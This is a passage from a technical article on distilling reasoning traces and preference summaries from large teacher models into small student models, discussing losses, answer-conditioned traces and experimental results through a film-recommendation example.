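Peng and colleagues got better results by having the teacher first outline the types of steps, such as "plan", "infer" and "evaluate", without specific values, and then fill in the outline. This lowered the steering score to 33.3. A student trained on these traces scored 40.0% on AIME 2025, up from 33.3% but still far below the untrained model.

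### When the answer is somebody's taste

With preference data, the teacher often has the answer before it writes its reasoning. *Think before Recommendation* (2025) describes a common way to build training sets for systems that predict ratings. The teacher receives the rating a user gave and writes reasoning to interpret it, and a smaller model trains on the result. *SelfDR* (2026), covered in a later section, likewise gives the model that writes its reasons information about the item the user chose. Every trace made this way is answer-conditioned, even when the teacher could have predicted the answer unaided.

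Suppose a developer tells the teacher that Mara gave *Ex Machina* four stars and asks why. The teacher can write that the film is quiet and close in subject to *Her*. If the developer had said two stars, the teacher could have written that the film is colder than *Her* and turns violent. Both arguments read well and describe the film accurately. An argument for a wrong rating can therefore consist entirely of true statements, whereas a mathematical argument for a wrong answer must contain a mistake.

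One direct test on recommendation data suggests that this can also reduce a recommender's accuracy. Lee and colleagues' results might lead one to expect no such loss, since ranking 20 listed films resembles selecting an option more than deriving a number.

Ye, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Rationales*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the next item a user would choose. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the traces, either from the user's history alone or with the chosen item in view as well. The researchers then measured how often a correct item appeared among the student's 32 suggestions:

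| Items | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts | 21.2% | 12.3% |
| Products | 16.6% | 10.8% |
| Short videos | 22.8% | 20.9% |

The hit rate fell by 42% for adverts and 35% for products, but by only 8% for videos.

A further measurement by Ye and colleagues suggests why. They calculated the log perplexity of the correct item after each trace, where lower means more predictable. When the teacher wrote the traces, the answer-conditioned ones scored 3.50 and the answer-blind ones 4.26. When the trained students wrote traces for new users, the order reversed: the answer-conditioned student scored 4.83 and the answer-blind student 4.60. A filter like MoRSD's, which favours traces that make the answer easy to predict, could therefore favour the worse training data.

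Mara's films show how this could happen. Two of her favourites, *Moon* and *Her*, feature a talking computer. A teacher given the answer *Ex Machina* can pick out that detail and build the trace around it. If the answer were *Contact*, it could pick *Arrival* instead and write about messages from aliens. The student learns to pick one detail confidently, but for a new user it has no answer to guide the choice.

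Ye and colleagues' student model had to generate a code for an item rather than choose from a short list, which is arguably closer to deriving an answer than to selecting one. The catalogues ranged from 161,000 adverts to 11.6 million videos. Catalogue size can't be the full explanation, though, because the largest catalogue showed the smallest loss.

For choices from a short list, the evidence is less direct. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge which of two replies people preferred. When trained on rationales written by a model that knew the preferred reply, the judge scored about 74% on familiar material, matching their best method. The same kind of training on traces it had written itself without knowing the answer gave 67.4%, no better than the untrained model. But on RewardBench, a broader test, the judge trained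 on rationales written with the answer known did worse than the untrained model. Mahan and colleagues suspect that those rationales were too unlike what the model would have written on its own.

*MLLMRec-R1* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used lists of candidates and hid the chosen item from the models that wrote the traces, to prevent after-the-fact explanations. It reports that some reasoning data can raise the student's reward during training but hurt its test results, and attributes this to hints in the text about the next item. Writing traces with the answer in view could therefore reduce accuracy on a task like Mara's, most likely for unfamiliar users or films, but the size of the loss is unknown.

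A student model may learn to justify a settled conclusion even if its accuracy holds up. This is an inference from the mathematics results, because Ye and colleagues judged traces mainly by whether they helped to predict the item and left the faithfulness of the reasoning to future work. The student might open its trace with "*Ex Machina* is the natural next film for Mara" and only then discuss quietness and scale. Like a rationale printed after a film's title, that discussion would come too late to influence the choice, but because it appears in the trace, people would take it for the reasoning behind the choice.

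A developer with a set of ratings can avoid this cause by hiding each rating, asking the teacher to predict it from the person's history, and keeping the traces whose predictions come close. This takes more attempts, and some of the traces kept will still be lucky guesses.

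## How the student is trained, and what a small model can absorb

Training on a set of traces adjusts the student's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the student's output is from the desired output. Developers have used several losses with teachers' rationales. The choice of loss affects accuracy, and it also determines whether the student's answer comes after its rationale and whether ignoring the rationale would raise the loss.

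### One text: trace, then answer

Most developers use supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, which trains the student to raise the probability of each token in an example text. The student reads the prompt x, and the example text is the teacher's trace r followed by the answer a. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, give a loss that for one example comes to

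L = −log P_S(r, a | x) = −Σ_t log P_S(r_t | x, r_<t) − log P_S(a | x, r)

P_S is the student's probability, r_t is token t of the trace, and r_<t is the trace before that token. The right-hand side separates the trace from the answer.

Suppose the teacher's whole text is "quiet films: *Ex Machina*", and count "quiet", "films" and the title as one token each. If the student gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.25, the loss is the sum of their negative natural logarithms, 1.61 + 0.22 + 1.39 = 3.22. A real trace might have 500 tokens and the answer only one, so the trace would supply 500 of the 501 terms. A student can therefore lower its loss a lot by learning to write like the teacher, without choosing better films.

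The answer comes after the trace, so the trace could influence it. But the loss doesn't require this, because Mara's history is still in the student's input when it predicts the film. Suppose one student gives *Ex Machina* a probability of 0.25 after "quiet films" and 0.01 after "loud films", while another gives it 0.25 after either phrase. Mara's training text contains only "quiet films", so both students have the same loss of 1.39 on the answer, even though only the first uses its rationale.

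Filtering for correct answers makes it easier for a student to learn to ignore the arguments in the traces. All the traces a developer keeps for one prompt end in the same answer, so the student could learn to go straight from the prompt to that answer without using the arguments. This is hard in competition mathematics, because a small model can rarely do a long calculation in one step. Putting a good film near the top of a list of 20 takes no such calculation, and a guess from the viewing history alone may be decent.

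### Two tasks, two outputs

An influential method from 2023 separates the answer from the rationale altogether. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, had PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, write labels and rationales for four language tasks. They then trained T5 models with between 220 million and 11 billion parameters. Each input appeared with one of two prefixes. After the prefix "label" the student had to write only the answer, and after "rationale" only the reasons. The loss is

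L = L_label + λ L_rationale

where λ sets how much the rationale counts. To continue the example, suppose the student gives *Ex Machina* a probability of 0.1 when it has no rationale in front of it. The label then costs 2.30, the two rationale tokens cost 1.83 as before, and with λ = 1 the loss is about 4.1.

Here the student writes the answer and the rationale in separate runs, which share only the input and the model's parameters, so it could give *Ex Machina* as the label but argue for *Gattaca* in the rationale. This lets a service skip the rationale when it needs only the answer, and the student then takes no more compute to run than one trained on labels alone.

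These are the accuracies, in per cent, of the 220-million-parameter student. The first two tests ask whether one sentence follows from another, the third covers everyday knowledge, and the last contains arithmetic word problems:

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.4 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| Rationale, then label | 88.9 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Two separate tasks | 89.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |

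Writing the rationale before the label barely improved this student's accuracy over training on labels alone, and slightly lowered it on CQA. Training it to produce the label and the rationale separately raised accuracy on every test, by six points on ANLI. Hsieh and colleagues also report that a T5 model with 770 million parameters beat PaLM on ANLI after training on 80% of the available data. These models are now very old, but the result shows that training on rationales can improve a student's decisions even when no decision depends on a rationale. A gain in accuracy is therefore no evidence that the student's stated reasons influence its decisions.

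A year later, *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2024) added a third loss term to tie the label and the rationale together. For each of these outputs, the term takes the highest probability that each token in the vocabulary reaches at any position, and it penalises differences between the two lists. This rewards the student for using the same vocabulary in both. The student still generates the label in a separate run, so the term encourages the answer and the reasons to agree without making the answer depend on the reasons.

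### The student writes, the teacher scores

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains a weakness of SFT that grows with the length of the text. The student trains on text the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. If it writes early on that Mara likes long films, and no teacher trace said so, it has to continue from a point that training never covered, and one mistake can lead to more. *On-Policy Distillation* also cites evidence that students trained on another model's text can pick up its style and confidence without its factual accuracy.

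In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each of its tokens. The loss is usually the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each position:

KL(π_S ‖ π_T) = Σ_v π_S(v) log [π_S(v) / π_T(v)]

π_S(v) and π_T(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v after the same preceding text. The divergence is zero when the two models agree completely. It is called "reverse" because the average is taken over the tokens the student would write, where SFT averages over the teacher's. For a token the student has actually written, *Muted Distillation* (2026) gives the score, or advantage, as

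A_t = log π_T(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_S(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y is the student's text. Suppose the student has written "Mara likes", and there are only three possible next words:

| Next word | Student | Teacher | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| quiet | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.47 |
| recent | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1.39 |
| loud | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

If the student writes "recent", training makes that word less likely here, and if it writes "quiet", training makes that word more likely. The divergence at this position is 0.5 × (−0.47) + 0.4 × 1.39 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.32.

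The teacher doesn't have to score all three words. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) sets out why scoring only the written one is enough. Let d(v) stand for log [π_S(v) / π_T(v)], which is the advantage with its sign flipped. The gradient, which tells training how to change the parameters, is

∇KL = Σ_v π_S(v) d(v) ∇log π_S(v) + Σ_v π_S(v) ∇log π_S(v)

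The second sum is the gradient of the student's total probability, which is always 1, so the gradient is zero. The first sum is an average over words the student might write, so one word drawn from the student gives a noisy estimate that is right on average. Sampling this way avoids comparing all the many thousands of tokens in a real vocabulary at every position, which takes too much memory.

As in SFT, the answer comes after the trace, and the standard loss covers both. But here the loss can differ between the two imaginary students from the SFT example. Suppose the second student writes "loud films" and then gives *Ex Machina* its usual probability of 0.25. With "loud films" in its context, the teacher might give that title only 0.01. The advantage is then log(0.01/0.25), or −3.2, which heavily penalises the student for ignoring the rationale.

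This pressure depends on two conditions. First, the student must sometimes write "loud films", or the situation never comes up. Second, the teacher's choice must depend on the trace it reads. If the teacher would pick *Ex Machina* from Mara's history regardless of the trace, it would also give the title 0.25, the penalty would vanish, and the student would learn to ignore its rationale just as the teacher does. A later section covers how on-policy distillation affects a student's use of evidence.

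Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the scoring with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because the ice melts. The 4-billion-parameter student treated the question as arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher, which solves the question correctly, gave the largest penalties to tokens that began a wrong line of thought. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because it was entirely predictable from the text before it. The scoring would presumably work the same way for a film recommendation. If the student claimed that Mara loves explosions and then recommended *Battleship*, the teacher could penalise the claim about explosions but would not penalise the title.

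The version the company used scores each token on its own, without regard to what follows. A sentence in the rationale therefore gets no credit for leading to a better choice of film.

On-policy distillation can take much less computation than the alternatives. Thinking Machines Lab started with an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 60% on the olympiad problems of AIME 2024 after SFT on 400,000 prompts, and used on-policy distillation to raise the score to 70% with about 77,000 more prompts. It estimated that SFT alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach that score, and that on-policy distillation reduced the computation by a factor of 9 to 30. Much of that estimate is extrapolated from a trend line. The Qwen team's figures, which Thinking Machines Lab quotes, are measured. They show a score of 74.4% after 1,800 hours of processor time with on-policy distillation, compared with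 67.6% after 17,920 hours of reinforcement learning.

The method needs the teacher's probability for each token, which providers of closed models often withhold, and the two models need compatible tokenizers. It also can't teach the student a word the student never writes, so developers usually run SFT first.

### Long traces and large teachers

A loss sets what training rewards, but a small model may lack the capacity to learn it. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, named this problem the Small Model Learnability Gap. They trained ten students by SFT on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. In one comparison, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters wrote long traces and an ordinary model of the same size wrote short ones. In the other, the teachers were ordinary models with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. These are the students'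 average scores on five mathematics tests:

| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
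| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better when trained on short traces, and larger ones did better with long traces. The pattern for teacher size is weaker. The small teacher clearly helped only students with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and at 3 billion the large teacher worked as well or slightly better.

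Mixing long and short traces worked better than using either kind alone. Li and colleagues combined one part long traces with four parts short ones, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9. They also found that the words that shifted most in the students' predictions after training were mostly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". A small student evidently picks up the teacher's style easily, whether or not it picks up the teacher's ability.

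Their experiment did not include the student's scores before distillation. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated it with that comparison added and found that distillation had made the student worse in most cases. The scores in the table therefore mostly show how much each kind of training harmed the student. The original experiment also kept only problems that both teachers solved. This isolates the quality of the reasoning, but it removes the hard problems that only the stronger teacher could solve.

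Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 tasks on which the students were far behind the teachers, such as sorting words, and let each teacher supply every example it got right. Distillation now helped on most tasks. Some sign of a gap appeared in 8 of 11 usable tasks when the teachers differed in size, but in only 2 of 10 when they differed in trace length. When one teacher was much better at the task, its students did as well as the other teacher's students or better. The stronger teachers helped mainly by supplying more correct examples, not better reasoning. Most of these results come from single runs on small test sets, and when the researchers repeated four tasks with three runs each, no gap appeared reliably.

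The size of the training set may explain some of the disagreement about long traces. *Through the Valley* (2025) found that small models often got substantially worse after training on 8,000 to 16,000 long traces, and attributed this to the small number of traces. Griot and colleagues used more than 280,000 and found that full traces beat shortened ones even for a student with 0.8 billion parameters. A developer with a few thousand traces about film preferences is much closer to the first case.

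In November 2026, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) examined what such training leaves behind in a small student, in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* They made teachers by averaging the parameters of a reasoning model and a short-answer model:

θ_T(λ) = (1 − λ) θ_R + λ θ_I

The teacher is the reasoning model at λ = 0 and the short-answer model at λ = 1, and it stops writing traces somewhere in between. (This λ is unrelated to the λ in the two-task loss.) The researchers trained three students with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on three such families of teachers, at six values of λ. In 41 of the 54 combinations, the student scored lower on competition mathematics than it had before training.

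They then looked at the parameters that training had added. In each layer, these changed the student along 16 directions, and students of the trace-writing teachers shared roughly five to eight of them. Deleting the shared directions removed most of the "wait" and "recheck" remarks and the long monologues, leaving short, complete solutions. In most cases, deleting the largest parts of the change worked about as well, so the shared directions are not the only ones that can be deleted to suppress this reflective style. The style had not made the students better at the problems, and none of these edits raised a student's average accuracy above that of the untrained model.

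### Fitting the text to the student

If a small model learns badly from text too unlike its own, a developer can change the text. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried this early on in *Aligning Teacher with Student Preferences for Tailored Training Data Generation*. They scored each of the teacher's rationales by showing it to the student as an example and counting how many other questions the student then got right. They then trained the teacher, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, to write rationales more like the high-scoring ones. They trained it to write more useful questions in the same way.

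A student with 2 billion parameters scored 37.6% on a set of 23 reasoning tasks after training on the original teacher's questions and rationales, and 42.0% after training on the adapted teacher's. Nearly all the gain came from the questions, since the student scored only 37.9% when trained on the original questions with the adapted teacher's rationales. When the researchers gave it worked examples at test time, the adapted rationales helped more, adding 1.3 points of the 3.4-point gain.

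Kim, Seo and Lee (2025), in *In Their Own Words*, went down to single tokens. Their method, reverse speculative decoding, has the two models write each trace together:

1. The teacher proposes the next token.
2. The student computes the probability it would have given that token.
3. If the probability is at least 1%, the token stays.
4. If it is lower, the student picks a token of its own instead.
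5. Both models continue from the resulting text.

Suppose the teacher has written that *Ex Machina* fits Mara's taste, and would next write "but" and say that the film turns violent. If the student gives "but" a probability of 0.4%, it might write "and" instead, and the teacher has to continue from "and".

The researchers used a teacher with 7 billion parameters and Qwen3-0.6B as the student, on 1,000 hard problems in mathematics, science and logic. The teacher solved 234 alone, and the pair solved 180 of those. For the other problems, the student trained on only the first 128 tokens of the failed attempts. These are its average scores on four reasoning tests, together with the share of each training set's tokens to which the student gave a probability below 1%:

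| Training data | Average score | Tokens below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.95 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1's traces | 20.64 | 6.70% |
| The 7B teacher's traces | 20.34 | 2.98% |
| The student's own traces | 25.80 | 0.00% |
| Joint traces, 1% threshold | 27.21 | 0.09% |
| Joint traces, 0.3% threshold | 24.45 | 2.02% |

Ordinary distillation lowered the student's score by more than five points, while training on the joint traces raised it by about one. The student had replaced only 0.64% of the teacher's tokens in those traces. Improbable tokens can't be the whole explanation, however, because the student's own traces contained none and training on them did not improve its score. There were also far fewer complete joint traces than the 1,000 from DeepSeek-R1, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the replaced tokens.

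The gain is modest. The largest part of it came from a multiple-choice science test on which guessing would give 25%, where the student rose from 24.75% to 26.77%. Joint traces made for this student did not help the other models tested, even larger ones from the same family. A student with 1.7 billion parameters improved with its own joint traces, but a Llama student with 1 billion parameters hardly did. Repeating the process three times on the same student made it substantially worse.

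Kim, Seo and Lee found that the improbable tokens were often logical connectives at points where the argument could branch. The student's replacements therefore fall where changing a word can matter most. The joint traces they compared with the originals seemed similarly complex, and all those used in full reached correct answers. But in a trace about taste, losing a "but" can remove a reservation without changing the answer.

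### Losing the trace in later training

A student that has learned to write traces can stop writing them if it is later trained on examples without traces. For example, a film service might distil a recommender once and then update it every month with new pairs of viewing histories and chosen films, but no traces. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) studied this kind of update in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* by further training four reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions whose answers had no traces.

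The study measured accuracy separately from how often the model wrote a complete, non-empty trace. For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the share of chemistry answers with such a trace fell to 0%, while accuracy on the same questions rose to between 50% and 57%. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have thought the update a success. The chemistry answers did contain an explanation before the final answer, so the models may have moved some of their reasoning there.

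After the update, Qwen3-8B also wrote valid traces less reliably on other subjects. On grade-school mathematics, it wrote one only 60% of the time. It answered correctly in 98% of those cases but only about half the time when the trace was missing or broken, for an overall accuracy of 80%. Some of that difference could arise if the model wrote valid traces mainly on easier questions.

The SFT loss causes this. Chat software often represents a missing trace as an empty thinking section, so the loss trains the student to close that section immediately. Leaving the section out did not reliably help. It protected Qwen3-8B's traces on mathematics better, but Llama-R1-8B's valid traces on chemistry fell to 0%, compared with 71% with the empty section.

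One remedy is to leave the empty section out of the loss, so that training neither rewards nor punishes it. Twist and colleagues found that this preserved many more traces in most of the models while still letting them learn the chemistry. Another is to have a teacher write traces for the new data. This kept nearly all of Llama-R1-8B's traces intact, but Olmo-3-7B's rate of valid traces on the mathematics test ended at 22%, mostly because the model stopped partway through. These measurements show only that a trace is present, not that it affects the answer.

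### Training on the trace alone

The opposite failure appeared in legal summarisation, which is closer to describing someone's preferences than mathematics is. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (Elaraby, Elhady and Litman, 2026) tested whether a teacher's reasoning about what to include would help a small model summarise long Canadian court opinions. The study used the SFT loss with three targets: the teacher's summary, its reasoning trace, or the trace followed by the summary.

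To collect the traces, they first told the teacher to think through how it would summarise the text and to output only its reasoning. Students trained on these traces often kept reasoning when asked for a summary and never wrote one. A student trained the same way to describe Mara's taste might discuss her ratings at length without saying what she likes.

The fix was to put the ordinary request for a summary back into the training examples while still counting only the trace's tokens in the loss. These are the resulting scores for students of Qwen3-14B, with the students' own thinking switched off during the test. The score is the share of important legal points that the summary covers correctly, as judged by another model:

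| Student | Untrained | Summary only | Trace only | Trace and summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.408 | 0.621 | 0.622 | 0.630 |
| 1.7B | 0.522 | 0.717 | 0.718 | 0.722 |
| 4B | 0.631 | 0.744 | 0.742 | 0.751 |
| 8B | 0.658 | 0.781 | 0.779 | 0.777 |

All three training targets worked about equally well, so the students learned almost nothing from the traces that they could not learn from the summaries. Students trained only on traces improved as much as the others even though they wrote no trace during this test, so the training itself had changed what they put in their summaries. Switching their thinking back on made almost no difference to the scores.

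How well the text suited the student seems to have mattered more. GPT-5-mini's summaries scored as well as Qwen3-14B's, yet the 0.6-billion-parameter student trained on them reached only 0.553. Training on summaries by legal experts lowered the 8-billion-parameter student's score from 0.658 to 0.526. The experts' text was the least predictable to the students, and Qwen3-14B's was the most predictable. This fits the findings on improbable tokens, though Elaraby and colleagues stress that it is only a correlation. Most of the improvement from distillation appeared after just ten training documents.

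After training on Qwen3-14B's summaries, the smallest student included more of the important points but was no more accurate. The share it left out fell from 55.9% to 31.3%, while the share it got wrong rose from 10.2% to 12.2%. Both kinds of error fell for the 8-billion-parameter student.

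## Learning to summarise a person's preferences

A model that summarises Mara's taste has to infer a pattern that would explain her ratings, and several patterns might fit. Her five titles and their star counts contain nothing about quietness, whereas a court opinion contains the points that belong in its summary.

Some inputs reveal more about a person's preferences than others. A rating shows only how much someone liked a film, while a review might add that it was too long. Developers of chat assistants usually work with ordinary conversations, or with pairs of replies and a record of which one the person preferred. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues point out that these choices don't show why the person preferred one reply. They therefore have a model infer what kind of person might prefer each reply. But if the model can describe a believable person for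 both replies, a believable description is weak evidence about the person who made the choice.

The output may be a sentence or two, like Mara's summary, or a list of keywords, or a structured record.

### Why text and not a vector

Recommenders have traditionally stored each person's taste as a vector, a list of numbers learned from their behaviour. Vectors are compact and can work well, but people can't read them, and a vector learned with one model is usually useless in another.

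Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) built *POPI*, a system for personalising chat replies. They chose to summarise each user's preferences as text mainly because any language model can take text as input without extra training, so a service can keep its users' summaries when it replaces the model that uses them. Users can also read and correct their summaries. But an outside company that receives a summary can read it too, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their training objective keeps personal details out.

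Correcting a summary helps only if the system relies on it. In POPI, the model that writes the replies gets no other information about the person, so any personalisation has to come from the summary. If a film recommender received Mara's ratings as well as her summary, it could keep following the ratings after she corrected the summary.

### Copying a teacher's summaries

The simplest way to train a summariser is SFT on a teacher's summaries. *Reason4Rec* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way, using summaries by ChatGPT. The model takes one past rating with its review and produces three lists of keywords, covering what the person liked, what they disliked and what they seem to care about in general. If Mara had written that *Armageddon* was "loud and far too long", the second list might contain "noise" and "running time". The system writes and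 stores these summaries in advance, so they add no delay when somebody asks for a recommendation.

ChatGPT is given the rating when it writes, but the student has it too, because the rating is for an item the person has already tried. The rating therefore doesn't cause the problem that answer-conditioned traces do.

Two more modules use the summaries. A reasoner reads up to ten summaries of the person's recent reviews, along with summaries of other people's reviews of a new item, and writes a paragraph on whether the person will like it. A predictor turns all this into a rating. On average, the predicted ratings were off by 0.54 stars for music and 0.60 for books, compared with 0.62 and 0.63 for matrix factorisation, an older method that uses only ratings. When Fang and colleagues replaced the summaries with the raw reviews, the errors grew on both datasets.

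Fang and colleagues also had two other teachers, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, write summaries. The three sets had an average semantic similarity of 0.92, and they concluded that the choice of teacher has little effect on this step. That may be right for keywords taken from a review, but similarity scores of this kind can be high even for texts that disagree about the same subject, such as "likes long films" and "dislikes long films".

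The reasoner was harder to train, because its teacher could use information that the student would never have. In one version, ChatGPT wrote the reasons after reading the person's actual review of the new item. The average error for music was 0.572 stars, worse than the system's 0.553 without reasons. Fang and colleagues suspect that these reasons relied on preferences that the person's history didn't show. In the final version, ChatGPT works from the history and sees the actual rating only if its first attempt fails. A filter then keeps a reason only if a separate model can predict the rating from it nearly as well as from the real review. This brought the error down to 0.544.

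In some systems a small model uses the teacher's summaries without learning to write them. In *Personas within Parameters*, Thakur, Agrawal and Mukund (2025) had GPT-4o write profiles of 200 people from their film ratings and explain why each person liked or disliked particular films. They then trained Phi-3-Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, to rate films as each person would. Training on the profiles alone gave mixed results. The root-mean-square error, which counts large mistakes more heavily, was 1.20 stars before training and 1.18 or 1.31 afterwards, depending on the training set. The best version, which also received GPT-4o's explanation for a similar film, had an error of 1.15. Without this training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an error of 1.16 using the profile alone. Every version used some text from GPT-4o, so the experiment can't show how much the profiles helped.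 Thakur and colleagues leave it to future work to train small models to write such profiles.

In *Re2A*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write preference summaries and measured both the losses and the savings. Their system is a shop assistant that sees a picture of the shop and talks to a customer. At each turn, a preference model writes a short piece of reasoning and then a "preference state", which lists what the customer needs, what they have ruled out and which object seems to fit. In one example, the customer wants storage near a desk but rejects light wood. The state records both conditions and lists a black metal shelving unit as the target.

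An 8-billion-parameter model learned this first, by reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues worried that training on the chosen items alone would teach it "superficial correlations", and they had no correct states to train on. They therefore had another model check each attempt against yes-or-no questions, such as whether it respects what the customer said earlier. The reward is the share of questions that the attempt passes:

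R = (1/|Q|) Σ_{q ∈ Q} f(O, q, X)

Q is the set of questions that apply to the current turn, O is the model's reasoning and preference state, and X is the scene and conversation. f is 1 if the attempt passes question q and 0 otherwise. The checker also makes mistakes. Three people who reviewed its decisions on 30 turns rated them 7.5 out of 10 on average.

A student with 4 billion parameters then trained on the preference states that the larger model had written. Lin and colleagues swapped it in and left the rest of the system unchanged. The table also includes ReGeS, the strongest competing system, which has no separate preference model:

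| Preference model | Correct item ranked first | False visual details | Time per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 48.1% | 5.2% | 2.34 s |
| 4-billion-parameter student | 46.7% | 8.2% | 1.84 s |
| None (ReGeS) | 39.5% | 15.2% | 1.22 s |

The student kept nearly all the accuracy and cut the time per turn by about a fifth. But in simulated conversations, the assistant described things that weren't in the scene over 50% more often. Only the preference model had changed, so the extra false details presumably came from its states. A developer who checked only whether the assistant found the right item would have missed most of the loss in quality.

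If ChatGPT infers preferences that a review doesn't support, a student trained by SFT learns to do the same, because the loss doesn't compare the summary with what the person does next.

### Rewarding summaries that help to predict choices

Alternatively, a second model can test each summary by using it to predict a choice that the summariser hasn't seen. The summariser receives a reward if the prediction is good. RLPF (reinforcement learning from prediction feedback) was an early system of this kind. Chen and colleagues describe it as training a summariser to write summaries that help predict the next item a person would choose.

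RLPF relied on a fixed predictor. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let the predictor learn as well, in a method they call PLUS. Their predictor is a reward model, which gives each possible reply a score r. For a person with summary z, the probability of preferring reply A to reply B is

P(A ≻ B | z) = σ(r(A | z) − r(B | z)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

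If the person preferred A, the summary's reward is log P(A ≻ B | z). The same formula would work for films. Suppose Mara preferred *Ex Machina* to *Battleship*. With the summary "likes quiet science fiction", the reward model might score the films 2 and 0, which makes her choice 88% likely and gives a reward of −0.13. With "likes science fiction", it might score them 1.1 and 1.0, which makes her choice only 52% likely and lowers the reward to −0.64.

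Training repeats these steps:

1. The summariser reads a few of a person's past conversations and writes a short summary.
2. The reward model uses the summary to score two replies from another conversation.
3. The log-probability of the reply the person preferred becomes the summary's reward.
4. Reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded summaries more likely.
5. The reward model then trains on the same summaries and choices, to predict the choices better.

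Because the reward model keeps changing, a summary that scores well early on may score badly later. Nam and colleagues therefore used PPO (proximal policy optimisation) for step 4, which limits how much each update can change the summariser. The method needs no teacher model, and the summarisers started as ordinary Qwen and Llama models with 3 billion parameters.

Nam and colleagues tested PLUS on invented and real preferences. In Pets, half the users like to read about cats and half about dogs, and a harder version tests the trained models on people who prefer birds or rabbits. UltraFeedback-P2 has users who value either helpfulness or honesty, and UltraFeedback-P4 has users who value different combinations of four qualities. PRISM contains real conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and some 20 language models. These are the percentages of choices that a reward model with 0.5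 billion parameters predicted correctly, where guessing would give 50:

| Information about the person | Pets | New animals | P2 | P4 | PRISM, known people | PRISM, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 49.5 | 58.1 | 53.5 | 59.8 | 62.9 |
| Learned vector | 100 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 54.2 | 60.4 | 59.1 |
| Past examples in full | 100 | 72.5 | 59.6 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.6 |
| Untrained summary | 96.2 | 85.8 | 59.9 | 56.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
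| PLUS summary | 99.8 | 93.7 | 69.4 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 59.7 |
| True or self-stated preferences | 100 | 100 | 69.1 | 70.6 | 62.6 | 62.3 |

Pets is too easy to reveal differences between the methods, but they appear when the methods are tested on new animals. Accuracy with the vector fell below chance on these animals, while the PLUS summariser had apparently learned to look for whichever animal the person liked. On P2, the summaries raised accuracy by almost ten points and worked as well as a direct statement of the person's preferences. On P4, they closed less than half of the accuracy gap between untrained summaries and true preferences.

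The results for real people are much weaker. With people whose other conversations were in the training data, PLUS beat untrained summaries by 1.6 points on about 1,000 test choices, a difference that could be due to chance. With new people, it did worse than both untrained summaries and a model given no information about the person. Nam and colleagues explain that such a model can do well by predicting what most people prefer, and that PRISM is small for the variety of people in it.

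Some of the PRISM summaries are a little generic and list preferences that few people would object to. One summary lists a balance between detail and brevity, and another lists detailed explanations that are also concise.

For anyone planning to distil a summariser, the most important result is that Nam and colleagues' reward model was less accurate with GPT-4o's summaries than with those of a small summariser trained alongside it. On P2, a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained to use GPT-4o's summaries reached 59.3% accuracy, compared with 69.9% when the same reward model was trained with a 3-billion-parameter summariser. A student that copied GPT-4o's summaries perfectly would presumably have stayed near 59% on P2. On P4 the difference was much smaller, 60.8% against 62.5%.

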